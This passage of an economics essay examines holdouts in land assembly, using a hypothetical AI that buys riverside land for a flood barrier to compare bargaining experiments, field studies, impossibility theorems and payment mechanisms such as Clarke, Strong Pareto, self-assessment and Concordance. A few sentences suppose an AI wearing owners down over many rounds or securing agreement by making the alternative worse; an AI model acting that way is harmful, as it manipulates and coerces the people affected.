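which is highest when *b* = (*V* + 50)/3. For the average buyer, with a value of 175, the best offer is 75 points. The actual opening offers averaged 58.6, and 84% of them were below the best offer for that buyer. An offer of 75 would satisfy both sellers a quarter of the time. An offer of 58.6 would satisfy both only about 3% of the time, even if neither of them ever bluffed.

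Buyers raised their offers in later rounds, but 60% of their final offers were still below the one-chance benchmark. Winn and McCarter call this "buyer holdout" and conclude that buyers caused more of the difficulty than sellers did. The comparison is a little unfair to buyers because, with five rounds available, a low opening offer may be a sensible way to find out who will sell cheaply. Sellers also accepted some of the low final offers. The nine negotiations that failed even though a deal would have created a gain are better evidence, because in four of them no seller had refused a profitable offer.

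Buyers with an alternative site made higher opening offers, averaging 64.4 points, although theory predicts lower ones. Winn and McCarter suggest that buyers without an alternative feared overpaying one seller and having too little left for the other. If so, fear of holdouts led buyers to make some of the low offers that sellers then refused.

Some sellers also accepted less than their land was worth to them, probably to avoid losing more of their earnings to delay. When the land was worth more to the sellers than to the buyer, they still sold it a third of the time. An AI that wears people down over many rounds could likewise get owners to agree to a project that leaves them worse off.

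### Evidence from real sales

Field studies have to rely on recorded prices and can't observe how much owners value their land. Cunningham (2013), in a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, took Seattle lots that developers later combined and compared their earlier sale prices with those of similar lots in the same area and year. Land that became part of a successful assembly sold for 18% more. The premium was smaller for lots that made up a larger share of the site, and there was some evidence that it was larger for lots near the centre, which a developer can't easily build around.

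We would expect this pattern if owners used their leverage, but honest owners could produce much of it too. Someone buying a single house can choose among those already for sale, while a developer assembling a site needs particular houses, including some whose owners had no plans to leave. Those owners would need a higher price even if none of them exaggerated. Attachment could also explain the higher premium on small lots. If two families would each need an extra $50,000 to give up their home, that sum is a larger percentage of the price of the smaller property.

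Cunningham's study also covers only completed assemblies. It leaves out projects that holdouts stopped and owners who would not sell at any price. *The Seattle Times* reported on one such owner, 84-year-old Edith Macefield, in *Big offer for tiny home leaves woman unmoved* (2006). She had turned down about $750,000 for a house and land assessed at $109,000, and the developers built around her. After her death, Berg (2008) quoted a friend who explained that she had wanted to die in the same house, on the same couch, as her mother. Because she refused, there was no sale to include in a study of prices.

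Estimates from elsewhere are similar and leave the same doubt. *From Today's City to Tomorrow's City* (Brooks and Lutz, 2016) found that land sold for assembly in Los Angeles carried a premium of 15 to 40%. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, holdouts may overestimate their leverage or have personal reasons to value their property far above its market price. The summary also includes zoning as a rival explanation, since rules that prevent large buildings can raise prices as holdouts do.

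*Hold out in land assembly for residential development* (Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts, 2021) came closer to isolating strategic behaviour. It used building permits, sales and the land register to study apartment projects in Flanders, Belgium. Plots with buildings sold for 17% more when they were part of an assembly, and the last such plot a developer bought cost another 9%. The extra 9% fits Miceli and Segerson's prediction that later sellers get more. Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts interpret it as a reward for strategic delay, but the last owner to sell may also be the one who least wanted to leave.

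Empty plots sold at no premium, even in projects that also included plots with buildings. That is surprising if leverage explains the premium, because the owner of an essential empty plot can block a project just as well as the owner of an essential house. Attachment to a home would explain the difference more easily. Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts concluded that differences in the lowest prices owners would accept could not account for the premium, but they had only property records, which can't measure what a home means to the family in it.

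### Owners who refused millions

An owner's later actions are sometimes better evidence of motive than the refusal itself. Mervin Raudabaugh, an 86-year-old farmer in Pennsylvania, turned down $15.7 million from data centre developers for his 261 acres. *Farmer turns down $15.7 million offer from data center developers* (Ma, 2026) reports that he instead sold the development rights for just under $2 million to a trust that will keep the land in farming. He told a television station, "I was not interested in destroying my farms." Sullivan (2026) reports that his mother had died in his arms in the barn, and that buyers had "hounded the living daylights" out of him.

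Anyone can say that a farm means more to them than money, but Raudabaugh also sold the development rights. That ended any chance of a better offer from the developers, which would make no sense for someone who was bargaining for one. He gave up less than the two sums suggest, since he still owns the farms. Journalists pick such cases because they are striking, so these cases don't show how common sincere refusals are.

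A case from Mason County, Kentucky, shows how a buyer's behaviour can affect whether landowners refuse or accept. An unnamed company approached dozens of landowners there about a data centre. Gioino (2026), in *Meet the 82-year-old Kentucky grandma who turned down $26 million*, reports that Ida Huddleston and her daughter, Delsia Bare, refused to sell for at least eight times the usual local price of farmland. Farm Policy News' *Farmers Increasingly Rejecting Data Center Bids for Land* (2026) reports Huddleston's account that she would have had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to find out more. She told the local station LEX 18 that the approach was "not a business deal, it's a mind harassment".

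Bare signed a contract to sell but later withdrew. She told reporters that she had signed partly because she feared the company would resort to compulsory purchase, and that developers who wouldn't identify themselves had pressured her. Her refusal was therefore a better guide to what she wanted than her signature. More openness might not have persuaded either woman, since both were attached to the land and feared that the data centre would pollute the area. But it would have let them judge the actual project and made their answers easier to interpret. Neither woman had a veto, since the company went ahead with land from other owners.

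How much an AI can learn from a refusal therefore depends on what it offered and how. In Winn and McCarter's experiment, about 83% of sellers would honestly have refused the average opening offer of 58.6 points, so a refusal at that price was weak evidence of bluffing. Only 10% would honestly have refused 95 points. A buyer who assumes that every refusal is a bluff has no reason to improve a low offer, and honest sellers will keep refusing it. An AI that bargained this way could cause a deadlock and mistake it for extortion. Higher offers would make refusals more informative, but the town can't afford to offer all ten owners Ruth's price.

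## Why honesty, vetoes and efficiency cannot all be had

Since the town can't pay everyone Ruth's price, the AI has to pay some owners more than others, and it has only their word for who needs more. Two arguments that bargaining would solve this problem fail when people's values are private. Buchanan and Tullock thought that rational people would eventually reach a deal in such a case. Economists often appeal to the similar "Coase theorem", which says that people who can bargain freely will reach the efficient outcome, so the barrier would go ahead whenever it yields more than the owners' true costs. With private values, one buyer and one seller lose a moderate part of what they could gain, but a large group can lose almost all of it.

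### One buyer and one seller

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a seller who owns one object and a buyer who may want it. Trade is efficient if the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more. They proved that no mechanism can guarantee this under the following conditions:

- Each trader knows only their own value, and the two values are independent, so neither gives any clue to the other.
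- Each value can lie anywhere in some range, without gaps, and the two ranges overlap.
- An extra dollar is always worth the same to each trader, and neither minds risk.
- Honesty is each trader's best choice if the other is honest.
- Each trader, knowing their own value but not the other's, expects to do at least as well as without a trade.
- The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

The last three conditions are mild forms of incentive compatibility, voluntary participation and budget balance. For example, a trader only has to expect to gain on average, and may still lose once the other trader's value is known. An owner with a veto could back out at that point, so allowing a real veto is an even harder condition to meet.

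The theorem covers every kind of haggling as well as formal auctions, because of the revelation principle. If both traders would play a bargaining game as well as they can, they could instead report their values in confidence to a computer, which would work out what each would have done in the game and carry out the result. Lying to the computer would have the same effect as playing the game differently, so neither trader would gain by lying. A mechanism with honest reports can therefore match the result of any bargaining procedure, and if no such mechanism is efficient, no procedure is. An AI mediator could do the computer's job, but it could not escape the theorem by inventing a better way to negotiate.

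Each side can profit by misstating its value. A seller who asks for slightly more than her value occasionally loses a deal, but otherwise gets a better price. A mechanism that removes this temptation and keeps trade efficient has to give her roughly the whole gain that her honesty makes possible, and do the same for the buyer. If a trade creates a gain of $40,000, the two would have to receive roughly $80,000 between them, which is more than the trade produces.

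Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated the smallest outside subsidy that would solve the problem. Let *F*₁(*t*) be the chance that the seller's value is below *t*, and *F*₂(*t*) the same chance for the buyer. The subsidy is

∫ *F*₁(*t*)(1 − *F*₂(*t*)) d*t*

taken over the range where the two sets of values overlap. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and $1 million, it comes to about $167,000 per meeting. That is exactly the average gain from efficient trade, so an outsider would have to put in as much as the traders create.

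Without a subsidy, the best mechanism for this case produces a trade only if the buyer's value is at least $250,000 higher than the seller's. A simple game that Chatterjee and Samuelson had analysed does equally well. Both traders name a price, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, a seller with a value of $300,000 asks for $450,000, and a buyer with a value of $450,000 offers about $383,000, so they miss a gain of $150,000. Trade happens in 28% of meetings instead of 50%. But the missed trades are the least valuable ones, so on average the traders capture 84% of the possible gain.

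This has exceptions. Suppose the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, all equally likely. Only a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3 should trade, and at a fixed price of 2 only they will. If there were a tiny chance of values in between, no mechanism would be perfectly efficient, but the fixed price would still be nearly so. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, found that efficient trade can also be possible when people's willingness to pay rises with their wealth, as long as their private information does not affect their preferences too much.

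The problem also disappears if only one person has a secret. If a single owner held all the land for the barrier, the AI could offer her the full $2 million, and she would accept exactly when her true cost was lower. She would keep the whole gain, which may seem unfair to the town, but the decision would be efficient. With two owners, the AI can't promise the whole gain to both.

In laboratories, people who talk to each other sometimes do better than the theory predicts. Schäfer (2017), in *Can Communication Solve the Holdout Problem While Preserving Property Rights*, reviews experiments with the game in which traders split the difference. Pairs captured about 80% of the possible gain when they could not communicate, 77% when they exchanged anonymous written messages, and 94% when they talked face to face. In another study, where participants knew whom they were dealing with, those who could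 communicate in person or in writing captured 98%.

Schäfer suggests that people dislike lying to someone they can identify. In Schäfer's own experiment on a simplified holdout problem, more participants acted on their true costs when the alternative was to lie to another participant. But people seem to find it easier to lie to an experimenter, and an AI that collects reports is more like an experimenter than a fellow participant, so it might not benefit from this reluctance. The AI might do better to have the owners state their costs to one another. However, Schäfer also cites an experiment on public projects in which groups negotiated freely in writing and still did no better than the theory allows.

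### Why large groups almost never agree

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that needs everybody's agreement. Each person attaches a positive or negative value to "yes" that only they know. Mailath and Postlewaite proved that if these values are independent and some very mild further conditions hold, the chance of an efficient "yes" falls to zero as the group grows.

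In the barrier example, a further condition for agreement to collapse is that the highest cost an owner could have is greater than the yield per owner, and stays greater as the number of owners grows. Otherwise the AI could pay every owner that highest cost and ignore what they said. *Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms* (Ledyard and Palfrey, 1990) gives a short proof of this limit for a population with two types of people.

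Mailath and Postlewaite also give an example in which everyone knows that "yes" is efficient, yet the chance of agreement still falls to zero. Knowing that a project is worthwhile isn't enough, because people also have to agree on who gets what. Their companion paper, *Workers versus Firms* (1990), applies this to employees who could earn more together by leaving for a new company. Each gets some private benefit from the present workplace, so they can't agree on how to divide what they would earn elsewhere. Their employer can therefore pay them less, as a group, than they contribute.

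Kominers and Weyl (2010) point out in *Concordance among Holdouts* that when sellers offer substitutes, as in an ordinary market, each additional seller makes it harder for any of them to affect the price. But when the buyer needs something from every seller, each seller's demand is a small part of the total and is unlikely to prevent the deal by itself, so each can ask for more.

Ledyard and Palfrey's method lets us calculate how bad the problem is for the barrier. Let one unit of money be $100,000, so that the barrier yields 2 per owner. Suppose each owner's true cost is either 0 or 3, which is Ruth's price, with equal chances and independently of the others. Let *p*₀ be the chance that the barrier goes ahead if a particular owner reports 0 and everyone else is honest, and let *p*₃ be the chance if that owner reports 3 instead. Any mechanism has to meet three requirements.

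- **Participation:** an owner with a cost of 3 loses 3 each time the barrier goes ahead, so her average payment must be at least 3*p*₃.
- **Honesty:** an owner with a cost of 0 could claim 3 and collect the same payment, and the barrier would cost him nothing. His average payment for telling the truth must therefore also be at least 3*p*₃.
- **Budget:** the barrier goes ahead with an overall chance of (*p*₀ + *p*₃)/2 and yields 2 per owner when it does, so the average payment can't exceed *p*₀ + *p*₃.

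Together these give 3*p*₃ ≤ *p*₀ + *p*₃, which means

*p*₀ ≥ 2*p*₃

A report of 3 must therefore at least halve the chance of the barrier. The risk of losing the barrier, and the payment that comes with it, discourages owners with no cost from claiming a high one.

In a large group, one report can't have that much influence. Suppose the barrier goes ahead if no more than *m* owners report 3. A single report then changes the decision only if exactly *m* of the other owners report 3. With *n* owners, the chance of this is at most about 0.8/√*n*, whatever *m* is, and more complicated rules can't give a report more influence on average. So *p*₀ − *p*₃ is at most 0.8/√*n*, and so is *p*₃, because it is no more than half of *p*₀. Therefore *p*₀ is at most 1.6/√*n*, and the overall chance that the barrier goes ahead is at most 1.2/√*n*.

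The true maximum falls even faster. If *p*₀ is at least twice *p*₃, then when the barrier goes ahead, on average at most a third of the owners can have a cost of 3, although half of all owners do. Having only three or four high-cost owners is not unusual in a group of ten, but having only a third in a group of a hundred is about as rare as getting 33 heads in 100 coin tosses.

| Owners | Chance that the barrier is worth building | Ceiling from one report's influence | Highest chance that any mechanism can achieve |
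|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 83% | 37% | 36% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 0.12% | practically 0 |

In the barrier example, two owners can have honesty, vetoes and efficiency together. The barrier yields 4 in total and should go ahead unless both owners have a cost of 3. If both report 0, the AI pays each of them 2. If only one reports 3, that owner gets 3 and the other gets 1. An owner with a cost of 0 then expects 1.5 whether he is honest or not, because a false claim of 3 earns him 3 half the time and stops the barrier the other half. In a larger group, the same false claim is much less likely to stop the barrier.

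Everyone is honest in the mechanisms behind these figures, and the barrier project fails because the payments needed to make honesty worthwhile exceed what the town can afford. The figures also depend on the assumed costs. If no owner's cost could exceed 2, the AI could pay everyone 2 and would always succeed. Most owners in the original example have costs of $60,000, so the two-type case exaggerates the danger for them. But that case is realistic for an AI that needs a whole population's consent to something that might badly hurt any one member. Under the conditions of the theorem, such an AI would almost never act.

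### Agreeing to a rule before knowing the costs

An efficient mechanism exists if people must commit to taking part before they learn their own values. In 1979, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet described one in which each person pays for the expected harm their report does to the others. The money can all stay within the group, unlike in the older Clarke mechanism. Each person does best by being honest if the others are honest, and the decision is always efficient. But Myerson and Satterthwaite note that a person who already knows their own preferences may expect to lose from taking part.

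In the two-type case, Ledyard and Palfrey's results imply that a plain vote is enough. Suppose the ten owners agree to build the barrier if at least four of them vote for it, and then to share the $2 million equally. An owner with no cost gains $200,000 and votes for it. An owner with a cost of $300,000 loses $100,000 and votes against it. Nobody has a reason to lie, and the barrier is built exactly when it is worth building.

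| When the owner considers the rule | Expected result of accepting it |
|---|---|
| Before knowing their cost | gain of $54,000 |
| Knowing that their cost is 0 | gain of $182,000 |
| Knowing that their cost is $300,000 | loss of $75,000 |

All ten owners would sign beforehand, but about half of them would veto the same rule once they knew their costs.

Hoffmann and Renes (2016), in *Flip a coin or vote*, found this pattern in an experiment. Participants in groups of three chose between two rules at a time for deciding on a shared project. The rules included d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's mechanism, a majority vote, a coin toss and keeping the status quo. Participants who did not yet know whether they would gain or lose from the project preferred the more efficient rule. Once they knew, those who would lose chose the status quo whenever they could.

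The result was different when the alternative was a coin toss. Participants who would lose from the project could no longer be sure of stopping it, so they preferred an efficient rule that at least took their views into account. In theory, a risky status quo can help in this way. Suppose the owners believed that, if they rejected the vote, there was an 80% chance that the town would build the barrier anyway and pay each of them $200,000. An owner with a cost of $300,000 would then expect to lose $80,000 by rejecting the vote and $75,000 by accepting it, so all ten would accept. But this works only because the town has taken away their veto. An AI that got people to agree by making the alternative worse would be threatening them.

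Early agreement fits an AI better if it applies to a general rule. Ruth already knows what her orchard means to her, so it is too late to ask her about a rule for this barrier. The AI could instead ask a town to adopt a rule for all future public works before anyone knows where they will be. Buchanan and Tullock placed people who choose a constitution in a position close to this. But people who own land by the river would still have some idea of where the works would go, and people who moved to the town later would not have agreed to the rule. Kominers and Weyl add that payments based on expected harm require a known joint distribution of people's values, which is hard to obtain in practice. An AI with good records of past projects might be able to estimate that distribution.

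Even if the AI solved these problems, it would sometimes have to act against a sincere objection. When the vote goes against Ruth, she loses $100,000, and the AI's only justification is that she once accepted the rule. Whether that is enough depends on how much an earlier agreement should count against a present refusal. Accepting a rule in advance is weaker consent than a veto provides, because a veto lets people refuse after they know what they stand to lose.

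### Money from outside

An outsider can also restore efficiency by covering the AI's shortfall. In the two-type case with ten owners, the AI would have to pay every owner enough to satisfy someone with a cost of 3, whatever they reported. If it built the barrier exactly when that was efficient, it would run short by $582,000 on average, which is more than the barrier's average gain of $537,000. As the number of owners grows, the subsidy approaches $100,000 per owner, while the gain approaches $50,000 per owner.

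The owners receive the subsidy, so it isn't wasted, but someone has to provide it. If the donors also have a veto, they join the group that must agree. Taxing people who have no veto solves the problem, but only by denying them the protection that the owners have. Garratt and Pycia mention a result by McAfee (1991) that efficient trade may be possible with a third party who has no private information and can absorb surpluses and deficits, provided the expected gains are large. An AI with its own funds could act as that third party, but it couldn't then spend the money on anything else.

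### When other people's reports can expose a lie

The theorems assume that owners' costs are independent, but real costs are often linked. If one family on the riverbank is deeply attached to its orchard, the family next door may be too. In the 1980s, the economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed how a mechanism can use such links to make lying expensive.

Suppose that two neighbours' costs match 75% of the time. The AI promises to pay owners whatever cost they report if the barrier goes ahead, but anyone who reports $300,000 must also accept a bet. The owner wins $150,000 if the neighbour reports $300,000 as well, and loses $450,000 if the neighbour reports 0. An owner whose cost really is $300,000 breaks even on average:

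0.75 × $150,000 − 0.25 × $450,000 = 0

An owner whose cost is 0 knows that the neighbour's probably is too, so for him the same bet is a bad one:

0.25 × $150,000 − 0.75 × $450,000 = −$300,000

This cancels the most he could gain by lying. Honest owners receive only their true costs on average, so the town can afford the barrier whenever it is efficient. Each owner can still refuse before the bets are settled, but the impossibility no longer holds.

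In theory the bets work even if the neighbours' costs are very weakly linked, but they must then be enormous. If the costs match only 51% of the time, an owner who reports $300,000 must face a bet that wins $7.35 million or loses $7.65 million. An honest owner would lose that bet 49% of the time. Few people could pay the loss, and any loser who still had a veto after hearing the neighbour's report would use it.

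The neighbours could also defeat the bets by lying together. If both claim $300,000, both win. They don't need a secret agreement, because an owner who expects the neighbour to claim $300,000 does best to claim it too. Honesty is still an equilibrium, but lying together is one too.

The most serious objection is that the bets punish people with unusual values. Suppose Ruth knows that her neighbours don't care about their land. Her honest report would look exactly like a lie, and she would expect to lose the bet. The calculation above assumes that an owner with a high cost also believes the neighbour probably has one, and Ruth doesn't. She would have to refuse the whole arrangement or give up her orchard for less than it is worth to her. An AI that introduced a veto to protect people like Ruth could hardly accept that outcome.

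An AI with a lot of side information could base the bet on its own evidence instead of the neighbour's report. For example, it could use how long a family has farmed the land and whether they have turned down earlier offers. This would prevent neighbours from lying together, but owners whose reasons don't appear in any record would still lose.

The AI could use the same information only to narrow down what each owner's cost might be. If it can estimate each of the ten true costs in the original example to within $50,000, it can offer each owner its estimate plus $50,000. Each offer is then between $0 and $100,000 above the owner's true cost, so the total is at most $1.82 million, which the town can afford. As with a single final offer to everyone, nobody gains by lying, provided the owners believe that the offers are final. All ten owners keep their vetoes, and Ruth gets at least $300,000.

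This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the AI has removed most of the private information on which they depend. Lena's true cost is -$20,000, so her offer can't exceed $80,000, and she might complain that Ruth gets several times as much. Owners who know how the AI makes its estimates also have a reason to change what it sees. The method is more likely to fail in large groups, because a single underestimate is enough to produce a sincere refusal. If each offer has a 99% chance of being high enough, and the AI's errors are independent, it has about a 90% chance of getting all ten signatures. With a million owners, it should expect 10,000 refusals.

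## Payments that make honest claims worthwhile

An AI that can't estimate people's costs closely has to ask people what their costs are, then pay them in a way that makes honest answers worthwhile. Economists have designed several payment rules for this purpose. No rule can guarantee honesty, vetoes, efficiency and a balanced budget all at once, so each one fails to guarantee at least one of them.

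To see how they differ, suppose five of the ten owners have a true cost of zero and five have a true cost of $300,000, but the AI doesn't know which are which. The barrier still yields $2 million and the true costs total $1.5 million, so building it would create a gain of $500,000.

| Rule | Barrier goes ahead? | Payment to an owner with no cost | Payment to an owner with a cost of $300,000 | What the rule gives up |
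|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | yes | $500,000 | $800,000 | a balanced budget |
| Strong Pareto, equal shares | no | none | none | some worthwhile projects |
| Self-assessment | yes | $0 before tax | $300,000 before tax | the right to refuse |
| Concordance, equal shares | yes | $200,000 | $200,000 | the individual veto |

### Paying every owner the whole gain

The economist Edward Clarke published his mechanism in 1971, ten years after William Vickrey had used the same idea for auctions. In the version that suits the barrier, every owner reports a cost, and the barrier goes ahead if the reported costs total no more than $2 million. Each owner then receives $2 million minus the costs that the other nine reported. An owner with no cost receives $500,000, because the others' costs total $1.5 million. An owner with a cost of $300,000 receives $800,000, because the others' costs total $1.2 million.

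An owner's own report doesn't enter into this sum. It affects only whether the barrier goes ahead, and the payment equals the highest cost the owner could have reported without stopping it. Suppose an owner whose true cost is $300,000 exaggerates:

- A claim of up to $800,000 leaves the payment at $800,000, so the lie gains nothing.
- A claim above $800,000 stops the barrier, and the owner loses a profit of $500,000.

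Understating a cost doesn't help either. If the other owners' costs came to $1.8 million, the payment would be only $200,000, and an owner who claimed a cost of $100,000 would get the barrier built at a loss to themselves. Reporting honestly is therefore safe whatever the other owners report, and no honest owner has a reason to use a veto.

However, the payments add up to $6.5 million, which is $4.5 million more than the barrier yields. Each owner receives their true cost plus the entire gain of $500,000. With *n* owners and a gain of *G*, the shortfall is

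(*n* − 1)*G*

so it grows with the number of owners and with the value of the project. For Ruth, Omar, Lena and their seven neighbours, whose costs came to $820,000, it would be $10.6 million. According to Kominers and Weyl, Green and Laffont showed in 1977 that few other efficient rules make honesty safe in this way. Those rules can adjust each payment by a sum that depends only on other people's reports. But an adjustment large enough to balance the budget would leave some owners worse off than the status quo.

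Owners could also exploit the Clarke mechanism by lying together. An owner who understates a cost raises everyone else's payment, so if two owners with costs of $300,000 both report zero, each receives $1.1 million instead of $800,000. If all ten report zero, the payments total $20 million. Colluding would be very attractive to owners if the AI had enough money to cover the ordinary shortfall.

### Fixed shares with a veto

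Grossman, Pincus and colleagues (2018), in *Second-Best Mechanisms for Land Assembly and Hold-Out Problems*, insist that owners have vetoes and that the mechanism finance itself, and they accept that some worthwhile projects will fail. In their Strong Pareto mechanism, buyers bid for the whole site, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Each owner has a fixed share of that payment and names the lowest price they would accept for their plot. The sale goes ahead only if every owner's share covers the price they named. Owners must take part, but they can name a price that nobody would pay.

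The town is the only buyer for the barrier, so suppose that the AI simply offers the full $2 million. With equal shares, each owner would receive $200,000. The five owners with no cost accept and the other five refuse. To satisfy an owner who has a 10% share and a cost of $300,000, the AI would have to offer

$300,000 / 0.1 = $3 million

so the town loses a barrier worth $500,000 more than it costs.

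Owners lose nothing by being honest, as in any single vote on fixed terms, because no owner can change the price. The rule also resists collusion better than the Clarke mechanism. A group of owners could push a blocked sale through only if the owner with the highest demand, relative to their share, agreed to lower it, and that owner would then sell at a loss. The other owners could offer to make up the difference, but they would then face the AI's problem of working out who really needed the money.

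Grossman and colleagues compare their Strong Pareto mechanism with other rules that make honesty safe whatever anyone else reports, pay for themselves and leave no honest participant worse off. They prove that none of these rules produces a larger total gain under some technical conditions, for example that a higher bid never reduces anyone's share. An owner's payment can't depend on their own report, or they would report whichever figure paid most. The technical conditions then limit payments to fixed shares of the bid. Any rule that respects vetoes has to reject a sale in which somebody's share is less than their cost. The Strong Pareto mechanism approves every other sale and gives the owners all the money.

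This comparison makes sense only if the shares are the same under both rules. If the five owners with high costs each had a 16% share and the other five each had 4%, they would receive $320,000 and $80,000 each, and the barrier would go ahead. Grossman and colleagues accept that the losses come from a mismatch between shares and true costs, and they suggest using public information to set better shares. But they show that owners with equal costs will do equally well only if all the shares are equal. An AI that gave larger shares to the owners it believed were more attached to their land would therefore sometimes treat owners with equal costs differently.

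Even the best rule of this kind can perform badly. In the previous section's two-type case, each of the ten owners was equally likely to have a cost of zero or $300,000, and the best mechanism got the barrier built 36% of the time. The Strong Pareto mechanism with equal shares succeeds only if all ten owners have no cost, which happens about once in 1,000 cases. Paying six owners $300,000 each and the other four $50,000 each raises the chance to one in 16. This is still well below 36% because the mechanism gives every owner a real veto and makes honesty worthwhile without trust in the neighbours, while the earlier figure relied on weaker forms of voluntary participation and incentive compatibility.

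### Declaring a price and paying tax on it

Owners like to report a low value when the government taxes their land and a high value when it wants to buy. Self-assessment sets these two incentives against each other. In the version economists Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 2008, each owner declares a price, pays a tax that rises with it, and must sell to any developer who offers that price.

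DeSantis and colleagues set out the calculation that makes the two pressures balance. Let *r* be the owner's true cost, *x* the declared price and *p*(*x*) the chance that somebody buys at that price. The government sets the tax so that each extra dollar declared adds *p*(*x*) dollars to the bill. But an extra dollar on the price also brings in one more dollar with probability *p*(*x*), so on average these two effects cancel. For an owner who doesn't mind risk, the remaining effect of raising the price is

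*p*′(*x*)(*x* − *r*)

where *p*′(*x*) is the rate at which the chance of a sale changes as the price rises, and is negative. If the declared price is above the true cost, raising it further drives away buyers who would have given the owner a profit. If it is below the true cost, raising it prevents sales at a loss. The owner therefore does best to declare exactly *r*. DeSantis and colleagues show that this is also true for owners who dislike risk.

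Suppose the yearly chance of someone buying Ruth's orchard falls evenly from 10% at a price of $0 to 0% at $1 million. Her true cost is $300,000.

| Declared price | Chance of a sale | Average gain or loss from selling | Tax | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 9% | –$18,000 | $9,500 | –$27,500 |
| $300,000 | 7% | $0 | $25,500 | –$25,500 |
| $500,000 | 5% | $10,000 | $37,500 | –$27,500 |

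If all ten owners declare their true costs, the AI can add up the prices, see that the total of $1.5 million is less than $2 million, and buy the land. No owner can hold out, because the rules don't let them refuse to sell. Ruth loses money to the tax even if she is honest, although the government could return the revenue in equal payments that don't depend on what each owner declares.

The rule wouldn't restore Ruth's right to refuse a sale. To protect the orchard, she would have to declare a value of $1 million and pay $50,000 in tax every year, about twice what she would owe if she declared honestly, and a richer buyer might still be able to take it. Someone who would refuse any sum of money has no honest price to declare, but would still have to sell to anyone who offered the price they declared.

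Self-assessment also requires owners to declare their prices before they know that the AI wants their land. If a purchase is certain, the tax under the formula equals the full declared price and leaves the owner with nothing. The government must also estimate the chance of a sale for every plot, and owners must believe the estimates. An AI that planned the town's public works could probably estimate them better than a tax office, but an accurate figure might reveal where it intended to build.

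A flat tax would be simpler, but it encourages honesty only if the tax rate happens to match the chance of a sale. An owner who thinks the chance of a sale is higher than the tax rate has reason to overstate their value, because they expect to gain more from the higher price than they lose in extra tax.

### Shares without an individual veto

Kominers and Weyl's Concordance rules also divide the buyer's offer into fixed shares, but an owner whose share is too small can no longer stop the sale. The barrier goes ahead if the reported costs add up to no more than the offer. If $2 million is split equally, each owner receives $200,000. The five owners with no cost each gain $200,000, and the other five each lose $100,000.

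Those five would like to stop the barrier, so they have a reason to exaggerate their costs. In the version that Kominers and Weyl prefer, an owner whose claim changes the decision pays a tax equal to the harm this does to the others. An owner with a cost of $300,000 could stop the barrier by claiming more than $800,000. The other nine would then lose $600,000, because they would have received $1.8 million for land worth $1.2 million to them. The owner would owe $600,000 in tax to avoid a loss of $100,000, so exaggerating would not be worthwhile.

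An owner can therefore buy a veto by paying what everyone else loses. In this case, that is worthwhile only if her true cost is above $800,000. She would keep her land, but she would have to pay $600,000, whereas an individual veto would have let her keep it for free.

Kominers and Weyl offer two guarantees instead. Owners have a collective veto, since as a group they never have to accept less than the land is worth to them in total, provided they can avoid the taxes. Each owner also has an approximate guarantee, which in Kominers and Weyl's words rests on "all but her own information". If the barrier goes ahead, an owner who doesn't try to influence the decision receives at least what her land would be worth if she valued it as the others value theirs, in proportion to her share. For an owner with a share *s*, whose neighbours have a total cost of *C*, the minimum is

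*sC*/(1 − *s*)

An owner with a cost of $300,000 can therefore count on $133,000, and an owner with no cost can count on $167,000. The owners who lose most can count on less because the formula leaves out their own cost. The formula works well for people whose costs are close to their neighbours', but gives little protection to someone like Ruth.

The approximate guarantee makes more sense in a large group, where a strict veto would almost always prevent agreement. If owners' costs are independent and nobody's share is too large, the differences between owners average out, one report rarely changes the decision, and Concordance approaches full efficiency. Kominers and Weyl point out that the buyer may then take nearly all the gain, since she can predict the total cost and offer only slightly more. In a large population where half the people have a cost of $300,000, an AI that bargained only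 for the town would offer about $150,000 each, so those with the higher cost would each lose $150,000. An AI that also weighed the owners' interests could offer the full $200,000, which would reduce that loss to $100,000.

Collusion is a threat here too, but it works in the opposite direction from the Clarke mechanism. If two owners with high costs each claim $1 million, the barrier fails and neither pays tax, because the other's claim alone would have stopped it. Kominers and Weyl warn that one owner might do the same by splitting a holding between two people. Two spoilers could also block the barrier this way without paying the tax.

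Grossman and colleagues observe that both their Strong Pareto mechanism and Concordance work better when the shares are based on good information. When the shares are wrong, some projects don't go ahead under the Strong Pareto mechanism, while Concordance underpays owners.

### What people did when a tax rewarded honesty

People may not respond to an incentive for honesty if they don't understand it. DeSantis and colleagues tested two taxes on 210 students, most of them in groups of one buyer and four sellers. Each seller's property was worth between $100,000 and $150,000 in experimental money. The buyer needed all four properties, which together were worth between $300,000 and $1.25 million to her. Participants knew these ranges but not one another's values.

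In the control condition, sellers could chat with one another and send price requests, and the buyer then made offers for up to five rounds. Each extra round cost the buyer five percentage points of her earnings, while delay cost the sellers nothing. A seller who kept a property paid a tax of 10% on a fixed value of $100,000.

Another set of groups followed the same procedure, except that a seller who refused to sell paid the 10% tax on the highest offer they had turned down. Miceli, Segerson and Sirmans had proposed this tax in 2008. The remaining groups used Plassmann and Tideman's self-assessment. After 20 minutes of discussion, each seller declared a price, and a computer bought all four properties if the total was below the buyer's value. There were 30 negotiations under each tax, and in 24 of them a sale would have created a gain.

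| | Ordinary tax | Tax on refused offers | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who held out | 48% | 52% | 94% |
| Average amount they held out for | $53,700 | $26,500 | $73,600 |
| Worthwhile sales completed | 50% | 79% | 83% |
| Share of possible gains captured | 41% | 50% | 92% |

A seller counted as holding out if they refused an offer above their value, after tax, or declared a price above it. The tax on refused offers roughly halved the amounts that sellers held out for but didn't make holding out less common. It led to more sales, partly because buyers were less likely to give up early. But the extra sales mostly offered smaller gains, and negotiations took just as long, so the increase in total gains was not statistically significant.

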